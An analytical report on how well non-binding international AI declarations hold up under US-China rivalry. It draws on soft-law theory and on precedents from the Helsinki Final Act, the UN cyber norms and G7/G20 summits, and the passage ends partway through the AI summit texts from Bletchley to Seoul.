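# Whether non-binding international AI declarations hold together under rival great-power pressure

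## What a non-binding declaration is and what it means for one to hold

A non-binding declaration is a text that governments adopt as a political commitment, with no legal duty to carry it out. Diplomats have used such declarations for decades in arms control, human rights, environmental policy and, more recently, the conduct of states in cyberspace. Since 2023 they have become the usual way for governments to reach agreements on artificial intelligence. The best-known early case is the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments endorsed in November 2023. Similar texts have followed from later summits, the United Nations, regional bodies in Asia and the Pacific, and groups led by the United States or China.

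The United States and China are the rival great powers in AI. Most of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are based in these two countries. Most other governments that sign these declarations rely on one or both of them for chips, computing, trade or military protection. A government deciding whether to sign therefore has to consider how the United States or China will respond, as well as whether it likes the text. No law obliges a government to stand by a declaration, so if declarations hold together under that pressure, it must be for other reasons.

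### How a declaration differs from a treaty

A non-binding declaration differs from a treaty in its legal effect, which its title doesn't settle. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that clarifies and develops international law, is still working out a definition. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional wording of the Commission's drafting committee as of June 2026. It covers any written agreement among states or international organizations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. The agreement must contain commitments, so a political statement that promises nothing isn't covered. To distinguish these agreements from treaties, the committee calls governments "participants" rather than "parties" and says they "adopt" a text rather than "conclude" it.

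The words "as such" allow for some legal effects. Some members of the committee pointed out that a non-binding agreement can still matter when lawyers interpret a treaty, because it is evidence of how states understand what they signed earlier. Fife also noted that such a text may have binding effects inside a participant's own legal system. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, had reservations about giving these agreements any weight in the interpretation of other international rules. He also explained that a text is non-binding because it is political in nature or comes under domestic law. People often confuse this with being unable to bring a claim over the text, but many treaties have no court to hear claims either.

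Scholars of "soft law", a loose term for international commitments that fall short of full legal force, often assess a text by how far it obliges, how precise it is, and how much power it gives a third party to interpret or apply it. Each is a matter of degree. A declaration ranks lowest on obligation and usually gives third parties very little power, but its drafters can make it as precise as they like. A government may therefore have to do more to meet a declaration with dates and numbers than a treaty full of promises to "endeavour".

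### Why governments choose the weaker form

It seems odd that states would choose a non-binding declaration when promises between them are already hard to enforce. Yet the legal scholar Guzman observes that states often make their promises even less credible by choosing soft law or by leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement.

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives what is still the standard answer to that question. Lipson argues that a treaty makes a promise believable because the government that signs it publicly stakes its reputation. An informal agreement has a less clear status, which is useful to governments that want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, get around ratification at home, settle things quickly and quietly, or stay free to change the deal or leave it. Such agreements can settle serious matters, as when the United States and the Soviet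 Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis. Later work on soft law adds that weak commitments intrude less on sovereignty, make compromise easier between governments that want different things, and let everyone learn before committing when nobody knows how a problem will develop. The last reason fits AI rather well, because a treaty that takes five years to ratify would regulate models that are no longer in use.

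These explanations focus on usefulness and leave out power. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, criticizes existing scholarship for this, since it mostly holds that states choose informal arrangements when these solve their cooperation problem better. Koremenos (2014) quotes the legal scholar Cogan, for whom informal agreements adjust authority to differences in power "when those differences cannot be acknowledged formally." It would be very hard to persuade the rest of the world to accept a treaty that gave two countries special status over AI, but a declaration can reflect the same imbalance through who drafts it, whom the host consults first and which paragraphs are quietly removed.

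### Who has to agree

Governments adopt declarations in two main ways. Under consensus adoption, a text passes only if no member objects, so each member holds a veto. Nobody needs to be keen; silence is enough. Under opt-in endorsement, a host or a group of sponsors opens a text for support, and it commits politically only those governments that put their name to it. A government that dislikes an opt-in text can stay away, but it cannot stop the others. (The UN General Assembly can also decide by majority vote, which lets a text pass over open opposition.)

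Consensus is more common in practice than in formal rules. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) reports data that Breitmeier, Young and Zürn collected on decision rules in international environmental regimes. Consensus or unanimity accounts for 47% of the formal rules but 79% of the rules that governments use in practice. Negotiators apparently prefer not to outvote one another even when the rules allow it.

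In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal set out the "law of the least ambitious program". He assumed that a decision needs the consent of every significant party, that governments weigh the expected consequences of each option, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Under these assumptions, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party."

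An illustration with invented numbers shows how much turns on the rule. Five states, A to E, negotiate over a declaration whose strictness runs from 0 to 10. State A would accept strictness of at most 8, B of at most 7, C 6, D 3 and E 2. Under consensus the strictest possible text is 2, because E blocks anything above it. Under opt-in endorsement the sponsors choose a level and see who comes:

| Strictness of the text | States that endorse it | Members |
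|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 6 | A, B, C | 3 |
| 7 | A, B | 2 |
| 8 | A | 1 |

A text with a strictness of 6 is three times as strict but loses two members, D and E. The sponsors have lost little if those are small states with no AI industry, but if they are the two countries that build most frontier models, the three remaining governments have made a fairly strict promise about models that are mostly built in other countries.

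Underdal himself later made much the same point when he limited the veto to "pivotal" parties, those without whom an agreement cannot work. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. Which countries are pivotal to an AI declaration probably depends on its subject. A declaration on training civil servants in developing countries can work without the United States or China, but one on how companies train frontier models mostly can't.

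Hovi and Sprinz found other gaps in the law, several of which matter for declarations. Pressure can make a reluctant state give way. In the 1980s Britain held out in negotiations over a European directive on large combustion plants, where the unanimity rule gave it a veto. Other members isolated it by compensating its former partners, and it conceded. The outcome if talks fail also matters. Once the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could in principle keep them in place by vetoing their removal, so the deciding power passed from the sanctions' sceptics to their supporters. A declaration offers much less of this protection, since a government that no longer supports last year's text can ignore it without a repeal vote.

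The order in which drafts are considered can also decide the outcome. Suppose one government wants a strong text and another wants a weak one, but both prefer either text to nothing. If the strong draft comes up first, the government that wants a weak text can block it, knowing that the other will then accept the weak draft. If the weak draft comes up first, the same reasoning leads to the strong text. A chair who controls the agenda therefore has some power even when every government has a veto.

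### Four tests of cohesion

Lawyers can judge a treaty by whether the parties comply with their obligations. A non-binding declaration creates no legal obligations, so judging it requires a wider measure. This report uses "cohesion" to mean how well a declaration holds, and assesses it with four questions.

- Do the members stay? Leaving a declaration needs no formal step. A government can repudiate the text aloud, but it can also just fail to sign the next one, so the lists of names from successive meetings are the evidence to compare.
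- Does the text keep its content? Here the comparison is between early drafts and the final version, and between one year's declaration and the next. A commitment to test models before release may turn into a commitment to discuss testing.
- Is there follow-up? National measures count, and so do reports, budgets, expert bodies and further meetings at which officials have to account for what they did.
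- Do governments renew it? They may reaffirm the text, adopt a successor, or let the whole series lapse when the host loses interest.

The example of the five states shows that keeping every signatory can conflict with keeping a strong text. A chair can nearly always keep everyone in by cutting whatever anyone dislikes, so a declaration has to be judged on both what it says and which states are missing. A failure on any of these tests also doesn't show that a great power caused it. Governments change after elections, ministries run out of money, and officials sometimes decide that the declaration was a bad idea.

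### High compliance can mean a shallow promise

A declaration can pass all four tests and still change nothing. This problem first came up in a dispute over treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars noticed that states mostly comply with their international agreements, with very little enforcement. They concluded that violations usually come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that the remedy is better management through clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

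In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually comply with their treaties, but disputed that this shows the treaties change what states do. In their example, a school board member checks whether cuts to music funding have done harm by counting wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in a better-funded one. She finds hardly any difference, but an orchestra that rehearses less can choose easier pieces. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep, and few will spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

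A compliance rate does not measure an agreement's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the five-state illustration, if every state already behaves at level 2 or better, the consensus text will have perfect compliance and zero depth.

Their argument uses a model in which two countries each charge a 100% tariff and consider a mutual cut. Each would gain from the cut, but would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The threat of a temporary return to high tariffs holds the deal together. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even a permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%, given how much the model discounts the future. Without punishment, the model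 supports no cut, which raises doubts about whether declarations can hold.

Most of the historical cases in the article suggest that states keep agreements that ask little of them. The SALT I interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and Japan broke it on a large scale, building one battleship 95% heavier than announced. Later arms treaties are harder to fit into this pattern because they removed whole classes of missile with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these treaties look deep, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains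 much of it. Their reply shows a weakness in the approach, since judging a treaty's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it, and honest people can guess differently.

### What dependence adds

So far each state has cared only about the text. Dependence, meaning reliance on a great power for things a country cannot easily get elsewhere, brings in a further cost. A state now endorses only if

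*b* > *k* + *p* × *L*

where *b* is its benefit from endorsing, *k* the cost of doing what the text requires, *p* the chance that a displeased great power punishes it, and *L* the loss if that happens.

A, B and C were all willing to sign the opt-in text at 6. Suppose each loses 4 units by carrying it out, while A gains 9, B gains 7 and C gains 5. Without outside pressure, all three come out ahead. A great power then signals that it dislikes the text, and each government estimates a one-in-five chance of being punished and a loss of 10 if it is, which adds an expected loss of 2. Signing is now worthwhile only for a government that gains more than 6, so A and B still sign but C drops out, even though it likes the text as much as before. Any chance of punishment above one in ten would have kept C out.

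A state may decline to sign a declaration because it fears a great power's reaction, even if nobody has punished it or made a threat. Outside observers see only a missing name, which looks the same as a lack of interest, so anecdotes reveal little about pressure, and much of the evidence has to come from statistical tests. A state may also endorse a text it doesn't care for because a great power wants signatures and might punish those who stay away. When rival powers press in opposite directions, many governments keep ties with both to avoid choosing, sometimes by signing both sides' texts and sometimes by signing neither.

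The effect of great-power pressure depends on the adoption rule. If states opt in individually, a great power has to pressure governments one at a time, and each success removes only one signatory. If the text requires consensus, the great power needs only one member dependent enough to object on its behalf. For example, if C agreed to veto anything above 1, the great power would not have to object itself, and the text would fall to 1 for all five states.

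How large *L* is, and how quickly it arrives, depends on what the country relies on. A supplier's government can refuse or delay export licences for chips, which hurts a country that is building data centres far more than one that already has them. Rented computing and closed AI models are easier to cut off, since the user never possesses the hardware or the model weights and access can end in a day. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give the supplier less leverage because users keep a working copy. Tariffs and lost investment take longer to do damage, but they affect voters and exporters who have never heard of the declaration. Military protection is the largest potential loss for any country that fears a neighbour, but it is also the hardest to use as leverage, because a threat to abandon an ally over a paragraph on AI safety is not very believable. In the formula,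 *L* is then very large and *p* very small. A country that depends on the United States for defence and on China for trade has to make a similar calculation for each.

### How drafters keep members in

Drafters have several ways to keep a hesitant government on the list of signatories. Most either make the text easier to carry out or reduce the risk that signing it will offend someone.

- Vague verbs. Governments that will not "commit to" something may agree to "promote", "encourage" or "explore" it, and "as appropriate" weakens whatever stands next to it.
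- Deference to domestic rules. A phrase such as "in accordance with national law" lets each government decide that its present law is already good enough. It is hard to object to, and it can reduce the depth of a commitment to nothing.
- Footnoted reservations. One government accepts the declaration apart from a paragraph or a term, and a note at the foot of the page records the exception. The rest of the text survives at its original strength, at the price of advertising the split.
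- A change of author. When consensus fails, the host can issue a chair's statement on its own responsibility, which summarizes the discussion and needs nobody's approval.

Vague wording makes a declaration shallower and also lets each side read its own meaning into the text. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, which was supposed to set out how the superpowers would behave towards each other. According to Lipson, the text was ambiguous and seemed to show that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions, which it did not. The political scientist Alexander George called its contents "a pseudoagreement". Such a text passes the membership test when it is signed, but the parties end up disputing its meaning later.

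### Cheap talk, or the start of something

Sceptics argue that declarations are cheap talk, which in game theory means a message that binds nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. On this view, leaders sign because it is easy and looks good, and then do what they were going to do anyway. Realism, the school of international relations that explains state behaviour by power and interest, has long taken a similar view of agreements in general. According to Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, realism's dominance after the Second World War pushed the study of compliance to the margins. The orchestra argument strengthens the sceptics' case because it explains away the evidence that their opponents would most like to use. Sceptics also worry that declarations may displace treaties. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat hard and soft law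 as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists, and a government that wants to avoid a treaty may find a declaration a convenient alternative.

Defenders reply that a written commitment changes what governments expect of one another and gives them grounds for complaint. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but from 1981 the State Department's position was that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. In 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that Moscow had violated "legal obligations and political commitments". Lipson explains that "political commitments" referred to SALT II. The Soviet government denied the charge and made accusations of its own, so both sides were publicly judging each other by a treaty that had never come into force. People don't usually accuse each other of breaking a promise they consider meaningless,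 though a sceptic can fairly answer that the argument was about violations.

Declarations can also create things that last, such as a regular meeting, a secretariat or a scientific report, and the managerial remedies of transparency and technical help need no legal force to work. Schneider and Slantchev's *Abiding by the Vote* models how governments can use a non-binding vote to reveal who supports an action and who would resist it, though cooperation in the model still depends on the parties caring enough about the future. More enforcement isn't always better. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of private contracts in which outside sanctions may crowd out the parties' own willingness to keep their word.

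Much of this disagreement is about what kind of problem a declaration addresses. If governments want a common format for reporting AI accidents, none of them gains by using a different one, and writing it down may be enough. If they want to slow the training of more powerful models, each gains by carrying on while the others stop, and the tariff model applies fully. Some cases fall in between. Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* finds that informal arrangements can last where the temptation to cheat is mild and the parties have outside options. It also traces a historical link between the polarization of power and formality in the design of security regimes, which is not encouraging for informal texts in a period of rivalry.

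Pressure complicates the sceptics' case in one respect, because other governments learn little from a signature only when signing carries no risk. A government that endorses a declaration against the wishes of the power that supplies its chips has put something at risk, so others can learn more from its signature than from twenty given under no such pressure.

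## Earlier declarations between rival powers

The AI declarations date back only to 2023, but two older non-binding declarations between rival powers have been around long enough to show how such agreements fare under strain. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 set out how the two sides of the Cold War would treat each other and their own citizens. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Governments still affirm both, although there is good evidence that Russia has broken them.

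### The bargain at Helsinki

The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since the 1950s. It had come out of the Second World War with new territory and several dependent states, but no general peace treaty had confirmed these gains. In return for confirming them, Western governments wanted promises on family reunification, marriages across borders, travel, foreign broadcasts and working conditions for journalists. According to a US government paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, these subjects reached the agenda only through "energetic efforts" by the United States, its allies and the neutral states.

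After two years of talks, 35 states signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), among them the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. In the third of its ten principles, governments accept one another's frontiers as inviolable, which was what Moscow wanted. In the sixth they renounce intervention in one another's internal affairs, and in the seventh they promise to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. West Germany, which had not given up on reunification, secured a sentence allowing frontiers to change "by peaceful means and by agreement". Even so, many people at the time saw the border clauses as a major diplomatic boost for the Soviet Union, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Helsinki Accords*.

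This kind of exchange across subjects is called linkage, and it is one way around the law of the least ambitious program. In the earlier illustration, state E would accept no text stricter than 2. If the others add a clause on frontiers that E badly wants, E may accept a human-rights clause at 5. The Helsinki negotiators also tried to stop any state from keeping only half of the bargain. They declared that all ten principles were of "primary significance" and that governments would apply them equally, interpreting each in light of the others.

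The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act were just as careful to avoid making a treaty. In the closing clauses they asked Finland to send the text to the UN Secretary-General, but noted that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, under which states register treaties. A treaty would have been a problem for the West because the United States had never recognized the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states and did not want to sign anything that looked like legal acceptance of it.

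The West gave up little on frontiers in the Helsinki bargain, since it had no plan to move them by force. Moscow would have given up a great deal by keeping its human-rights promises, but hardly anyone thought it meant to keep them. A review of *The Helsinki Effect*, a book on the Final Act's influence, recalls the widespread assumption that non-intervention would take precedence whenever it conflicted with human rights.

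### Citizens who offered to help

Two sentences in the Final Act mattered more than their drafters probably expected. Governments promised to publish the text at home and make it known as widely as possible, and they confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". Soviet newspapers duly printed the Final Act in full.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a handful of others in Moscow founded the Group for Assistance in the Implementation of the Helsinki Agreements in the USSR. As the name suggested, members offered to help the government do what it had already promised. They collected reports of abuses and passed them to the West. Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the party leadership that Orlov had pressed an American diplomat, Richard Combs, to get Washington to recognize the group officially and use its findings in dealings between governments, including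 at the coming conference in Belgrade. The KGB's memo *About Measures to End the Hostile Activity* (1977) reported in January that Orlov's circle had prompted similar groups in Ukraine and Lithuania, and that their members were sending more material abroad to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity. The dissidents of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia cited the Final Act that same month. An American committee, Helsinki Watch, followed in 1978 and later grew into Human Rights Watch.

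The Soviet authorities responded with arrests. They sent Orlov to a labour camp, and by 1982 so many members were in prison or exile that the few who remained disbanded the group. This continued earlier policy. In a memo that the National Security Archive (2016) describes, Andropov had counted 860 political prisoners and 63,108 people who had received "prophylactic treatment", meaning KGB warnings, between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought.

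Judged by compliance, the seventh principle failed for at least a decade. But the memos suggest that the Final Act had some effect, because they show a powerful security service worrying about a meeting, with a set date and place, where other governments could bring up the evidence.

### A meeting that was already in the diary

Negotiators had argued over how far to turn the conference into an institution, and they settled for little more than a meeting in Belgrade in 1977, where governments would review how each had carried out the Final Act and decide whether to meet again. The conference's rules of procedure would still apply, so every state kept its veto.

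The Belgrade meeting went badly. Arthur Goldberg, the former Supreme Court justice who led the US delegation, raised individual cases by name, and Soviet diplomats called this interference in their internal affairs. The closing document of March 1978 contained little of substance beyond an agreement to meet in Madrid in 1980, and judged by its content alone, the process would have seemed a failure.

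The Madrid meeting lasted almost three years, through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. It ended in September 1983, days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Governments nonetheless agreed to hold a conference on military confidence-building, which Moscow wanted, and expert meetings on human rights and human contacts, which the West wanted. Linkage still worked eight years after the Helsinki Final Act because each side could get the meetings it wanted only by accepting the other's.

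At talks in Vienna from 1986 to January 1989, governments created a procedure that let any of them demand information about a human-rights case and expect an answer. In 1991 they added the Moscow Mechanism, which lets a state with the backing of nine others have experts investigate a serious threat to human rights without the target state's consent. This way around the veto developed over sixteen years, with a good deal of luck, from a weak promise to hold one review meeting. Forty-five states used the mechanism in March 2022 to examine Russia's conduct in Ukraine.

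Scheduling a follow-up meeting in the Helsinki Final Act seems to have helped because the process would then continue by default. Without a follow-up clause, a government that wanted another meeting would have needed everyone's consent. With the Belgrade meeting already scheduled, a government could end the process only by walking out in public, and Moscow valued the clause on frontiers too much to do that.

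### Did the Final Act change anything?

In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) makes the best-known argument that the Helsinki Final Act contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe. In his account, it made the treatment of citizens a normal subject of East-West diplomacy and gave scattered opponents of the regimes a common platform. Communist leaders had signed it for legitimacy, and they would lose some of that legitimacy if they repressed people who quoted the text, or some control if they tolerated them.

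Sarah Snyder's history of the activists attributes more influence to people than to the document. According to the Wilson Center's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, Snyder shows that the activists' network influenced both Western and Eastern governments, which then adopted policies that fostered organized dissent, freer movement for East Germans and better human-rights practice in the Soviet Union. Bloed (2023), in a *Book Review* of her work, considers it obvious that the Helsinki process played some role. Scholars have mostly disagreed about whether that role was decisive.

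However, there are many other explanations for the end of the Cold War. Snyder (2011, *Introduction*) lists Soviet economic stagnation, the arms race, the influence of ideas and the power of personality among the predominant ones. The timing also supports sceptics of the Final Act's influence. The Soviet state had crushed the Moscow group three years before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and repression eased when he decided to ease it. In 1989 he chose not to use force to save the governments of Eastern Europe, which no clause in the Final Act could have compelled him to do.

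The claim that the Helsinki Final Act was decisive looks too strong, and it seems hard to settle because there is no Cold War without the Act to compare. There is good support for the more modest claim that activists and Western diplomats benefited from having a written standard and a regular occasion to apply it. They benefited because people outside the signatory governments took up the text, which may not happen with an AI declaration addressed to ministries and companies.

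### What consensus did to the OSCE

In 1995 the conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 members and still takes most decisions by consensus. Russia flagrantly broke the principle on frontiers when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but it neither left the OSCE nor was expelled. At a ministerial meeting in December 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister listed the Final Act among four texts that Moscow had signed and violated, and said, "Four documents. Four signatures. Four lies", according to LB.ua's *Сибіга закликав ОБСЄ посилити тиск на Росію та реформувати Організацію* (2026).

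The veto has done the most damage where OSCE members must regularly agree to continue an activity. OSCE observers had watched the conflict in eastern Ukraine since 2014 under a mandate that all members had to renew every year. Russia vetoed the renewal a month after the invasion, and the mission closed, according to Kommersant's *Европа поверила во второе пришествие миссии* (2025). Scheduling can also work the other way, as with the Belgrade meeting, which was going to happen unless someone stopped it.

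OSCE members also failed to agree on an annual budget after 2021, so the organization ran on monthly allotments based on that year's figure of just over 138 million euros, as Liechtenstein reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (2026). Rivalry between great powers explains only part of the deadlock. According to The Organization for World Peace's *OSCE Resolves Long-Standing Fiscal Deadlock In A New 2026 Budget* (2026), Russia had vetoed budgets because it objected to election monitoring and the human-rights office, but Armenia and Azerbaijan had also used their vetoes over the OSCE's role in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict.

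The United States then applied more direct pressure, threatening in 2025 to leave the OSCE unless members cut the budget by more than 10% (The Star, *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years*, 2026). In March 2026 members agreed a budget of about 123 million euros, roughly 11% below the previous one. The OSCE (2026) announced that it would have to cut more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff. In November members agreed a budget for 2027, again of 123 million euros, but they could not agree on a chair. Turkey was blocking Cyprus, according to the Russian envoy cited in TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland’s Lugano* (2026), and the ministers left on 4 December without a deal. A senior Swiss official warned in Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026) that if nobody takes over after 31 December, there will be no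 permanent council and no decisions.

None of these vetoes repealed any part of the Final Act. Governments cannot easily amend or cancel a consensus text once they have adopted it, so the principles of 1975 still stand in full, even though the organization that developed from them struggles to function.

### Eleven norms for cyberspace

Russia first brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998, and from 2004 the UN handled it mainly through groups of governmental experts, small panels that report only by consensus. Savage's *2015 GGE Norms* lists experts from 20 states in the 2014–2015 group, including the United States, Russia and China. The group agreed on eleven norms of conduct, including that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, attack another country's emergency response teams for cyber incidents, or knowingly let others use their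 territory for wrongful attacks. The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote in resolution 70/237 and called on all members to be guided by it, as UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains. All 193 member states therefore supported the report or at least did not object to it.

The 2015 United Nations GGE report asked fairly little of governments. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, noted that much of the language came from earlier reports and that Washington had been promoting the norms. The experts also wrote that norms do not seek to limit or prohibit action otherwise consistent with international law, so a government that considered its own cyber operations lawful could endorse the report without changing them.

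The next group tried to go further, but its 25 experts broke up in June 2017 without a report because they could not agree on how existing law applies to cyber operations, particularly the right of self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. The Cuban expert publicly objected that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. His American counterpart complained that some participants seemed to think their states could act there without any constraint. The 2015 norms were unaffected, since they needed no renewal and nobody had proposed to withdraw them.

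A year later the process split in two. Russia sponsored resolution 73/27, which set up a working group open to all UN members and contained an altered list of norms. The United States sponsored resolution 73/266, which set up another group of 25 experts. The General Assembly passed the Russian text by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12. The votes in favor total 257, and the UN has 193 members, so at least 64 governments voted for both. These governments hedged between the two powers, and their only expense was sending diplomats to twice as many meetings.

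In 2021 both rival forums reported by consensus and built on the 2015 norms rather than producing competing sets. The most likely explanation is that their membership overlapped. Russia, China and the United States took part in both, so any of them could have vetoed a hostile rewrite in either. Each sponsor also wanted its own forum to succeed, and neither could disown a text it had helped write without giving the other an easy victory. The open group widened support for the norms, because governments without a seat in the expert group could now affirm them directly. All UN members have since done so, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*.

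Follow-up was more limited. The open group recommended that states complete, "on a voluntary basis", a model survey of what they had done to implement resolution 70/237, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. A government that wants to conceal its conduct can therefore decline to complete the survey.

In December 2021 the United States and Russia sponsored a joint resolution on cybersecurity, and two months later Russia invaded Ukraine. A second open working group kept meeting during the war, and in July 2025 it agreed by consensus on a permanent UN mechanism, with regular sessions and a review conference every five years. This gave the cyber talks a fixed calendar, though any state could still veto a decision. The Helsinki process had a much more limited calendar from the start.

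### The norms survived, but did anyone obey them?

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. This was a clear case of damage to infrastructure that serves the public. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for this attack and others. That October, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers, who are unlikely to stand trial in the United States.

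The response took almost five years and came from governments acting on their own authority. No UN body ruled that anyone had broken a norm, because the norms don't make anyone responsible for such rulings. There is only the EU's statement, the US indictment and the Russian denial, so a government that prefers to believe Russia can still do so.

The norms did give governments a standard to cite when they accused a rival of cyberattacks. The EU accused Russia of disabling part of the Viasat satellite network as its troops invaded Ukraine in 2022, and protested that this went against expectations of responsible behaviour that all UN members, including Russia, had set. The attacks continued, but Russia never repudiated the norms, and in 2025 it agreed to a permanent body to discuss them. Perhaps Russia stays in the talks because taking part demands little of it. It has also wanted a binding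 cyber treaty on its own terms for many years, and it needs a forum in which to argue for one.

The cyber norms have held up well in membership, renewal and wording, most likely partly because they did not restrict operations with military value. Their survival is not evidence that they restrain a great power when such an operation is at stake.

### When the United States disowns a text

Russia has broken declarations while still claiming to support them. The United States, by contrast, has twice openly rejected a leaders' declaration.

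In June 2018 the leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, met at Charlevoix in Canada. Their communiqué included a paragraph on the Paris Agreement that covered every member except the United States, which accepted the rest, including language on a rules-based trading system. President Trump then left early. When Justin Trudeau, the host, told reporters that Canada would retaliate against American steel and aluminium tariffs, Trump announced from his plane that he had instructed US officials not to endorse the communiqué.

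Linkage weakened support for the communiqué. Most of the text had nothing to do with steel, but a single endorsement covered the whole document, so a quarrel over tariffs also ended American support for passages on oceans and girls' education. The other six governments kept the text as it was. The effect was visible a year later at Biarritz, where President Macron gave up on a long negotiated communiqué and issued a single page. All seven governments supported it, but it contained far less for them to agree to.

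The G20 had a harder test in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, citing claims about the treatment of white Afrikaners that South Africa rejects. It told South Africa that without American agreement there could be only a chair's statement. Because the G20 works by consensus, this amounted to a veto by an absent member. South Africa required consensus only among those attending, and the leaders adopted a full declaration at the opening of the summit.

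Argentina said that it could not endorse the declaration. President Milei shares Trump's dislike of much that was in the text and probably needed no prompting, although the 20-billion-dollar currency swap his government had concluded with the US Treasury a month earlier makes Argentina look like a dependent member objecting on a great power's behalf. The host noted Argentina's position and carried on, so the strength of a veto under consensus depends on the chair's willingness to honour it.

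Days later Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Florida. Governments that rely heavily on the United States, such as Japan and South Korea, had joined the same declaration and faced no such penalty. Washington could single out a host much more easily than it could punish nearly the whole G20, which suggests that any one signatory is less likely to be punished when more governments sign together.

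## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits test this more directly than the G20 because each government decides individually whether to endorse a declaration. The summits so far have been hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but China did not endorse Seoul's and the United States did not endorse Paris's. By New Delhi, most of the language on safety had gone. It is less clear whether its loss is closely related to the missing endorsements.

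### Bletchley had both powers and the strongest warning

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and most of the declaration is about safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Because the declaration is opt-in, New Zealand could join almost a year later, in October 2024.

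The governments concentrated on frontier AI. They were concerned about deliberate misuse and about systems that don't do what people intended, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration's strongest sentence refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States and China both signed the declaration, and no later one in the series contains similar language.

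Their promises to act on these risks were much weaker. They said companies that build frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities. The governments' own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate". The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The depth of commitment was low because a government with no AI safety policy could endorse all of this without adopting one. The promises to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024 were at least easy to check later.

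A smaller group discussed testing on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, so it did not need the approval of everyone at Bletchley. It lists the United States, Britain, eight other countries and the EU, and ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It does not list China or any Chinese company. Britain had in effect produced a general text for everyone and a more practical one for friendly governments, which is one way to avoid setting a single level of strictness for all.

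### China endorsed neither of the Seoul texts

The Seoul summit produced two main government texts with different memberships, neither of which included China. Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024 and annexed a statement of intent on safety science to it. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they represented ten countries and the EU. These are the same governments named in the Bletchley statement on safety testing. The next day, ministers from a wider group adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which lists 27 countries and the EU.

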